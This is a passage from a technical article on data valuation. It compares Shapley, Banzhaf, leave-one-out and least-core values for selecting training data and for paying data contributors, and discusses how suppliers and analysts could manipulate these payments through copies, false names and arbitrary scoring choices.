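They also do not meet the first condition, because every sampled set contains exactly 25,000 images. Adding 1 to every coefficient and subtracting 25,000 from the intercept leaves every prediction for such a set unchanged, so the data cannot determine the sum of the coefficients. Only the penalty determines that sum.

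In the four-example game, if we use only pairs, the average score with an example minus the average score without it is −0.67 for a, 4.67 for b, and −2 for both c and d. These numbers sum to zero, as they always do when every coalition has the same size. Example a gets a negative number although adding it never lowers the score, because a pair that includes a has to leave out another example. Ilyas and colleagues prove that least squares on random halves recovers such differences, up to a constant factor. The differences are useful for comparing examples but carry no information about the total.

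### When group effects do not add

Near-duplicates can each have a small value even when the model depends on them as a group, as in the earlier case of two identical records. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that smaller random training sets help because they often leave out whole groups, so the datamodel spreads a group's effect over its members. But a datamodel fitted this way may miss cases where a prediction depends on only a few images.

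Saunshi and colleagues analyse an extreme example in which a network classifies a test image correctly exactly when its training set contains at least 11 of 21 related images, each included with probability 0.75. Any one image is rarely decisive, so the values of ten of them sum to only about 10 percentage points. The effect of those ten as a group is 96 points, because the network is almost always correct when all ten are present but only 4% of the time when none are, since all 11 others must then be included.

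They prove a general bound in which the ratio of the group effect to the sum grows exponentially with group size. The printed bound is too strong, since it implies a group effect of more than 500 points in this example. But the sum can still be far too small, as the example shows.

Choosing a different score can remove the problem. In a smoother version of this example, the probability of a correct prediction levels off near 100% as more related images are added, but the log-odds keep rising by the same amount for each image, so group effects add exactly on that scale. Saunshi and colleagues suggest that this may be why datamodels work well with margins, which also keep rising after the prediction is correct. Accuracy, the usual utility in data valuation, stops rising at that point.

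They also trained networks on overlapping random sets and compared the outputs, which let them estimate how closely margins follow an additive formula without fitting a datamodel. For almost half of 1,000 test images, the squared error of the best formula was less than 10% of the average squared margin. The fit appeared worst for images with an average margin near zero.

Part of that pattern arises because they divide the error by the average squared margin, which is large whenever the average margin is far from zero, even if the margin hardly varies between training sets. In the four-example game, the Banzhaf formula leaves 8% of the variation unexplained, but its error is only 1.4% of the average squared score.

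### Choosing the highest-valued examples

Someone with room for k examples often keeps the k with the highest values. This selects the set of size k with the largest sum of values, so it works only if larger sums indicate better sets.

*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* proves that, for an arbitrary utility, knowing only the Shapley values doesn't guarantee a better-than-chance decision about which of two sets scores higher. Any decision rule has one worst-case rate of correct answers when the first set scores higher and another when the second does. These two rates sum to at most 1, which tossing a coin also achieves. This is because many different utilities produce the same Shapley values.

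The theorem needs one exception, for the comparison between the full set and no data. Efficiency makes the Shapley values sum to the difference between their scores, so the values determine which is higher. With three or more examples, this is the only comparison between two sets that the Shapley values determine for every utility function.

The paper illustrates the problem with three clients who supply data from three sources, A, B and C. In one case, each client has data from a different source, so any two clients cover two thirds of the test set. In the other, clients 1 and 2 both have data from A and B, and client 3 has data from C. Clients 1 and 2 together still cover only two thirds, but either of them with client 3 covers the whole test set. All three clients have a Shapley value of ⅓ in both cases, so the values give no reason to include client 3.

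The Banzhaf values are also ⅓ in both cases. The leave-one-out values differ, because removing client 1 or client 2 does not lower the utility in the second case. But the paper extends its theorem to both Banzhaf and leave-one-out values, so these values can mislead someone who relies on them when the utility is different.

Selection by Shapley value is optimal for some kinds of utility. One is a training set with k clean examples and some bad ones, if replacing a bad example with a clean one never lowers any coalition's score. The k highest values then belong to an optimal set. Another is a utility of the form

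U(S) = f(w₀ + Σ wᵢ), with f increasing

where the sum runs over the members of S. Each example adds a fixed amount, and f converts the total into a score. For instance, some kernel classifiers predict a label by adding up weighted votes from the training examples, so whether they classify one test example correctly has this form.

The four-example game does not have this form, because a alone scores more than b alone, but ac scores less than bc. Even so, choosing by Shapley value gives one of the best sets at every size. Choosing by Banzhaf value does so for sets of two and three, but when choosing only one example, it picks b, which scores 6, instead of a, which scores 12.

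Experiments with logistic regression fit the theory. On clean datasets, the examples with the highest Shapley values did about as well as an average random set and much worse than the best of 50,000 random sets. When many labels were wrong, the highest-valued examples matched or beat the best random set. Experiments with flipped labels can therefore make data values look more useful for selection than they are on clean data.

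### Counting each validation example separately

Tian and colleagues identify two problems with choosing the examples that have the highest values. First, a single number does not show which predictions an example helps with. In one of their datasets, two training examples had the same Shapley value for overall accuracy, 0.0036, but their values for individual validation examples had a correlation of only 0.18. Second, summing values counts an example's help in full even on predictions that the chosen data already get right.

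Their selection method, discussed earlier, is called NASH. For each validation example v, it uses a utility of 1 if the model classifies v correctly and 0 if not. It then looks for the set M of the required size that maximises

− Σ exp(−λ · φᵥ(M))

where the sum runs over the validation examples, and φᵥ(M) is the sum of the chosen examples' Shapley values for v. The parameter λ controls how quickly extra credit stops mattering. If λ is 1, raising φᵥ(M) from 0 to 1 improves the objective by 0.63, but raising it from 3 to 4 improves it by only 0.03. The method therefore favours examples that help with predictions the current set gets wrong. It adds one example at a time, choosing the one that improves the objective most.

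This needs no extra training, because calculating a model's accuracy already requires its prediction for every validation example. Selecting 10,000 of 20,000 training examples, using 5,000 validation examples, took about 53 seconds.

Tian and colleagues tested the method on small tabular datasets, each with 200 training and 2,000 validation examples, and on text datasets with up to 25,000 training examples. The models ranged from logistic regression to the language model Llama-2-7B. Without added label noise, choosing the examples with the highest Shapley values was sometimes worse than choosing at random. In the main comparisons, NASH did better than both Shapley and random selection at every selection size. Adding wrong labels made the plain Shapley ranking more useful, as in the earlier study, but NASH still did better.

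These results are validation accuracies. Since the method chooses examples by their effects on individual validation examples, its advantage on new data could be smaller, particularly where the validation set is small. The dataset for recognising whether one sentence implies another, for example, has only 277 validation examples.

The theory behind the method is weaker than the experiments. It assumes that a training example never helps the prediction for a validation example in one coalition and harms it in another. In the dataset that was checked, violations made up at most 0.16% of the sampled contributions for any training example. But adding one example rarely changes a particular prediction, so a low rate was likely anyway.

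Under this assumption, they derive a bound on how often the sum of the values wrongly predicts whether a model trained on a random set classifies v correctly. They report about 0.4% for choosing 400 of 2,000 examples, but their formula gives about 50% with the inputs they list, which is no better than guessing.

The remedy does not depend on efficiency. Tian and colleagues use the total value for each validation example to motivate their choice of λ, but tune λ directly in practice. The method also improved selection with Banzhaf and Beta(16,1) values, which do not sum to the full model's score. Beta(1,16), like Beta(1,4), still performed poorly.

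## Paying data contributors without a fixed total

Wang and Jia say in their introduction that data values can create incentives for sharing data and guide policies on monetizing personal data. Their argument that utility is not money doesn't apply to these uses, because someone has already put a price on the score.

*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) calls a payment rule budget-balanced if the payments add up to exactly the value of the model trained on everyone's data. Suppose that a different person supplies each example in the four-example game, and that a buyer budgets one dollar per point, or $24. Shapley payments add up to exactly $24. Banzhaf payments add up to $25.50, so the buyer has to pay $1.50 more than the budget. Leave-one-out payments add up to $12, so the buyer keeps half the budget.

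### Rescaling the Banzhaf values

The simplest fix is to multiply every Banzhaf value by 24/25.5. Then a gets $7.06, b gets $7.53, and c and d get $4.71 each. The ranking stays the same and the payments match the budget.

However, rescaling breaks linearity, as it did for the leave-one-out values. Suppose a second buyer pays on a score that gives 4 points to any coalition containing a. If the two buyers pay separately, a gets $7.06 + $4 = $11.06. If they pool their budgets and add their scores, the Banzhaf values sum to 29.5 but the budget is $28, so a gets $10.92 after rescaling. The other three suppliers share the 14-cent difference, although the data hasn't changed.

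Rescaling fails more seriously when the values sum to nearly zero. Suppose three suppliers, x, y and z, have conflicting records. Their data score 12, 10 and 8 alone, but the pairs xy and xz each score 6, and yz scores 4. The table shows the payments when the full set scores 5 and when it scores 4.

| Payment rule | Full set scores 5: x, y, z | Full set scores 4: x, y, z |
|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf | 1.75, −0.25, −1.25 | 1.5, −0.5, −1.5 |
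| Rescaled Banzhaf | 35, −5, −25 | −12, 4, 12 |
| Shapley | 3.33, 1.33, 0.33 | 3, 1, 0 |

In the first case, the Banzhaf values sum to 0.25, so the factor is 20, and y and z would have to pay a combined $30 toward x's $35. In the second case, the sum is −0.5, so the factor is negative and the ranking reverses. A one-point change in one score, which a different random seed could easily cause, changes x's payment by $47 but each Shapley payment by only 33 cents.

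Burnat and Davidson prove a bound on how much rescaled payments can change when a supplier manipulates the data. The bound holds only if the sum of the values stays above a positive minimum, and one of its terms grows with the inverse square of that minimum.

If no example ever lowers the score, the sum of the Banzhaf values can't be negative, but it can be small. In the earlier learning curve for 1,000 examples, the Banzhaf values sum to 1.8 points, while the full training set gains 38.7. Scaling the values to sum to that gain multiplies each value and its error by about 22. Suppose training noise has a standard deviation of one point, and we have 400,000 training runs and use the best sampling method described earlier. The noise in one supplier's payment is then about 180% of the average payment for the rescaled Banzhaf value and 13% for the Shapley value, leaving out any error from imperfect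 predictions of the scores. Before rescaling, the Banzhaf value has less noise in absolute terms, but with a fixed budget, the accuracy of payments depends on the relative error.

### Keeping efficiency and giving up linearity

Rescaling can still be a deliberate choice. *Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026) studies federated learning, in which organisations train a model together without sharing their raw data. Each organisation, or client, sends an update to a server, and a protocol called secure aggregation reveals only the sum of the updates to the server. This rules out most coalitions, leaving only the starting model, the full model, models with one client's update, and models with all updates except one.

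Their *Fair-Private* score averages the two marginal contributions that a client can calculate from these models:

α(i) = ½ [U(N) − U(N∖i)] + ½ [U(i) − U(∅)]

α(i) is a semivalue that puts half its weight on i's marginal contribution to the empty set and half on its marginal contribution to the set of everyone else. Each payment is α(i) times U(N), divided by the sum of the α's. In the four-example game, the α's are 8, 5, 4 and 4, and the payments are $9.14, $5.71, $4.57 and $4.57.

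Jaramillo Velez and colleagues give up linearity because they consider efficiency indispensable when the budget is fixed. On CIFAR-10 and three medical image datasets, their scores ranked the clients in an order closer to the Shapley ranking than leave-one-out did.

Their argument against linearity is weaker. They say the axiom assumes that contributions are additive and independent, which is rarely true in federated learning. But linearity is about adding two utility functions, not two clients' contributions, and the Shapley value satisfies it however strongly the clients' data interact.

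They also state that no score can be linear, efficient and compatible with secure aggregation. This is too strong as worded, because equal division meets all three conditions. It becomes true if we add the null player axiom and there are at least four clients. With three clients, the available models cover every coalition, so the Shapley value meets all four conditions.

Under secure aggregation, each client has to calculate its own *Fair-Private* score and could exaggerate it. To prevent this, the same paper defines a second score, *Everybody-Else*, which uses only measurements by the other clients. This score does not satisfy the null player axiom, so a client with useless data can still get paid.

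### The least core

Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *If You Like Shapley Then You'll Love the Core*, also keep efficiency and give up linearity, but they do it to find payments that give no group of suppliers a reason to leave. A division of the budget is in the core if every group gets at least as much as it would score alone. The four-example game has no such division, because the examples' individual scores add up to 12 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 30 and only 24 is available.

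The least core makes the largest shortfall e as small as possible:

minimise e, subject to Σ x(i) = U(N) and x(S) + e ≥ U(S) for every coalition S

Here x(i) is the payment to i, and x(S) is the total paid to the members of S. In the game, the solution is 7 for a, 9 for b, and 4 each for c and d, with e = 5.

We can check that no division does better by looking at the coalitions a, acd, bc and bd. Together they contain each example exactly twice, so their payments always sum to 48. Their scores sum to 68, so the four shortfalls sum to 20 and at least one must be 5 or more.

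| Payment rule | a | b | c | d | Largest shortfall of any coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least core | 7 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Rescaled Banzhaf | 7.06 | 7.53 | 4.71 | 4.71 | 5.76 |
| Shapley | 7.67 | 7 | 4.67 | 4.67 | 6.33 |
| *Fair-Private* | 9.14 | 5.71 | 4.57 | 4.57 | 7.71 |

If several divisions tie for the smallest e, Yan and Procaccia choose the one with the smallest sum of squared payments. Li and colleagues prove that this choice satisfies all the standard axioms except linearity.

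Yan and Procaccia see little need for linearity, because one can define the utility on the whole test set instead of adding up values for single test examples. But this doesn't help two buyers who have separate scores and budgets. The least core keeps some of the benefit of linearity. If we add the payments from two games, no coalition's shortfall in the combined game exceeds the sum of the two e's. Unlike the rescaled Banzhaf value, the least core also passes the test with two buyers, since a gets $11 whether they pay separately or together.

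*Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (2024) interprets core payments as prices that a buyer must pay to keep the data available, and compares this to auctions for packages of goods. But diminishing returns make such prices hard to achieve. In the learning curve for 1,000 examples, symmetry makes equal payments of 0.039 points each a solution. A group of 64 examples would gain 35 points alone, but gets only 2.5. The smallest possible e is therefore about 32.5 points, or 84% of the total to be shared. The least core limits the incentive to leave as much as possible, but here the incentive remains large. Whether a group would actually leave also depends on whether another buyer would pay for its smaller model.

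Most tests of the least core measure how well it ranks data, not whether suppliers stay. Yan and Procaccia found that it compared favourably with the Shapley value when computing time was limited. Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado (2023), in *[Re] If you like Shapley, then you’ll love the core*, repeated their experiments and found the least core better only at identifying the most valuable examples. The Shapley value's detection rate for flipped labels was about 50% higher. The results in *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* also varied between datasets.

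*Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (2026) reports that one way of choosing among least-core solutions beat the Shapley value in removal tests and beat the smallest-squares choice in nearly every comparison. So it matters which least-core solution is chosen, as well as whether the least core is used at all.

Li and colleagues give up linearity as well as efficiency. They fit an additive formula to the utility, as in the Banzhaf value, but replace the squared error with other error measures, which makes the values nonlinear.

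Their case against linearity includes an example with two utilities. The Shapley value gives the best possible order for adding four players under each utility, but the worst possible order under their sum. They found the example by random search, and its scores rise and fall far more than a learning curve normally does.

These methods aim to rank data and can be unsuitable for payments. One of them minimises the largest error. In the four-example game, its best formula is 3 points plus 6 for each example, so all four suppliers get a value of 6, even though example a scores twice as much alone as any other. The values sum to 24 here only by coincidence.

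### Merging and splitting suppliers

A supplier can also influence payments by changing the list of players. If a and b merge their data and sell as one supplier, they get $15.50, the same as the total they got separately, because the Banzhaf value satisfies 2-efficiency. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) note in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* that replacing efficiency with 2-efficiency in the list of axioms singles out the Banzhaf value instead of the Shapley value.

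Under the Shapley value, a and b receive $15.33 as a merged supplier and a total of $14.67 as separate suppliers, so merging earns them 67 cents at the expense of c and d. Merging can also reduce a supplier's payment. A supplier that owns both a and c receives $11.67 with one account and $12.33 with two.

Under 2-efficiency, two contributors who merge keep their joint Banzhaf value, but the total can change. When a and b merge, the values of c and d fall from 5 to 4.5 each, so the sum drops from 25.5 to 24.5.

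Rescaling therefore removes the protection that 2-efficiency provides. Merging raises the combined payment to a and b from $14.59 to $15.18 of the $24 budget. This gain of about 60 cents is almost as large as the gain under the Shapley value.

The protection also covers only two-way splits. If a supplier that owns b, c and d splits its one account into three, its payment rises from $16 to $18 under the Banzhaf value, but only to $16.33 under the Shapley value.

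### Copied data

Copying is different from splitting because it adds players without adding information. Han and colleagues study a supplier who submits k extra copies of the same data under new names. They assume that a second copy never raises the score of a coalition that already has one. Only coalitions without any copies then matter, and the supplier's total payment is

Σ (k+1) · C(n−1, s) · pₙ₊ₖ(s) · m(i, s), with s running from 0 to n−1

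where m(i, s) is the supplier's average contribution to coalitions of size s in the original game, and pₙ₊ₖ(s) is the weight on a single coalition when there are n+k players. Under the Shapley value, each copy moves weight towards small coalitions. Under the Banzhaf value, the original payment is multiplied by (k+1)/2ᵏ, which is 1 for one extra copy, ¾ for two and ½ for three.

If the owner of a submits extra copies in the four-example game, the combined payments for all the copies are:

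| Payment rule | No copies | One extra copy | Two extra copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 7.67 | 9.07 | 9.80 |
| Banzhaf | 7.50 | 7.50 | 5.63 |
| Rescaled Banzhaf | 7.06 | 7.74 | 6.67 |
| Leave-one-out | 4 | 0 | 0 |

As copies are added, the Shapley payment approaches 12, the score of a alone. Han and colleagues prove that this payment never falls with added copies if utility has diminishing returns. The condition fails for b, which contributes more when added to one other example than when added to none. Its owner would gain 40 cents from the first copy but would receive only $6 after many copies.

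The unscaled Banzhaf value does not reward copying. Rescaling the values to a fixed total makes one extra copy profitable, because the copy lowers the values of b, c and d and so raises the scaling factor. A buyer with a fixed budget therefore cannot rely on the theorem for the unscaled values.

Han and colleagues propose another rule, the *Robust Shapley value*, which reduces the Shapley weights on small coalitions without increasing any others. In the game, the suppliers receive $5.67, $6, $3.67 and $3.67, a total of $19, so the buyer keeps $5 of the budget. If no supplier ever lowers the score, the payments cannot exceed the budget, and they usually fall below it.

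*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) keeps Shapley payments and defends against copying by changing the market rather than the weights. Participants also receive value from the trained model, and the utility includes that value. For markets with a single task, the paper proves that a participant cannot gain by submitting a copy, provided that the function that measures the gain from a model meets certain conditions.

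### False names

Splitting data between accounts leaves no copies to detect. Burnat and Davidson give an example with two suppliers, A and B, whose data score 1 together and 0 separately, so each supplier has a Shapley value of ½. If A divides its data between two accounts and all three parts are needed to score 1, each account gets ⅓, so A gets ⅔ in total. They conclude that no rule can pay accounts their exact Shapley values and also prevent every supplier from gaining by using false names.

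Their example rules out many payment rules besides the Shapley value. All the accounts are interchangeable, so any symmetric rule that pays out the whole budget must divide it equally among them, and a supplier with k accounts gets k/(k+1) of it. The least core, the rescaled Banzhaf value and the *Fair-Private* score all have this weakness, and giving up linearity does not remove it.

With k accounts, A receives a total of k/2ᵏ under the unscaled Banzhaf value, which is ½ for two accounts and ⅜ for three. A therefore gains nothing from false names in this game, but only because the total payout shrinks. When A uses three accounts, A and B together receive ½, and the other half of the budget is left unpaid.

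Burnat and Davidson also simulated a market of eight suppliers with 60 examples each, and trained logistic regression on the data. The table shows a cheating supplier's payment as a multiple of its honest payment.

| Attack | Shapley | Beta(2,2) | Banzhaf, not rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the data between three accounts | 1.60 | 1.41 | 0.93 |
| Copying examples and using extra accounts | 1.74 | 1.48 | 0.70 |

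They did not test rescaled Banzhaf payments, so the last column does not show what would happen with a fixed budget. They warn that rescaling can turn a loss from splitting into a gain.

One proposed solution is to group accounts or examples that appear to have the same source, value each group, and divide that value among its members. When examples were grouped by similarity, the Shapley gain from copying fell from 1.74 to 0.96. The gain from splitting stayed at 1.61 because the accounts held different examples, and only knowing who owned each account brought it back to 1. With a loose similarity threshold, the method also merged independent suppliers and raised the gain from splitting to 1.84.

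This defence works with any semivalue, so a buyer can use Shapley values for the groups and keep the budget balanced. The defence depends on evidence of where the data came from, which no choice of weights can provide.

### Payments that depend on the analyst's choices

Even with honest suppliers and a balanced budget, the analyst must choose how to score each coalition. Suppose the analyst in the four-example game decides that one example is too few to train a model and gives each example on its own a score of 0. The full model is unchanged and the Shapley values still sum to 24. But a's payment falls from $7.67 to $6.17 and b's rises from $7 to $7.50, which reverses their order. The Banzhaf value ranks b first under both scorings, but a's rescaled payment falls from $7.06 to $6.

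Hannah Diehl and Ashia Wilson measured such effects on real datasets in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*. They varied one choice at a time:

- the size below which a coalition counts as untrained, up to 10% of the dataset
- whether to measure regression error as the mean squared error or its square root
- how much a false positive costs relative to the benefit of a true positive, from 1 to 1.5

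The Shapley payments were scaled so that the average person received one share. In a credit dataset, changing only the treatment of small coalitions could move the median person's payment by about five shares, and some people's by up to 15. The Shapley values added up to the model's total gain under every treatment, so the efficiency axiom did not prevent these shifts.

Diehl and Wilson compared how much rankings change under different arbitrary choices when using the Shapley value or the Banzhaf value, which drops efficiency. When they changed the treatment of small coalitions, the Banzhaf rankings were much steadier, as expected, because the Banzhaf value gives those coalitions little weight. When they changed the error measure or the penalty for false positives, the Banzhaf rankings were about as unstable as the Shapley rankings.

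Leave-one-out avoids more of these problems. It doesn't use small coalitions, and its ranking stays the same under any increasing transformation of the score, such as taking the square root of the error and keeping the sign. But it still depends on how the score weights different mistakes, and it pays nothing for data that someone else has copied.

A dishonest analyst could exploit this freedom. Any semivalue is a weighted sum of scores, so the analyst can find the treatment that most benefits a favoured group at each coalition size separately. Diehl and Wilson prove that finding a nearly optimal combination takes few extra evaluations compared with calculating the values exactly. Each choice may be defensible on its own, which makes the manipulation hard to detect. Fixing the scoring rules before anyone knows whose payments they raise would limit this manipulation under any semivalue.
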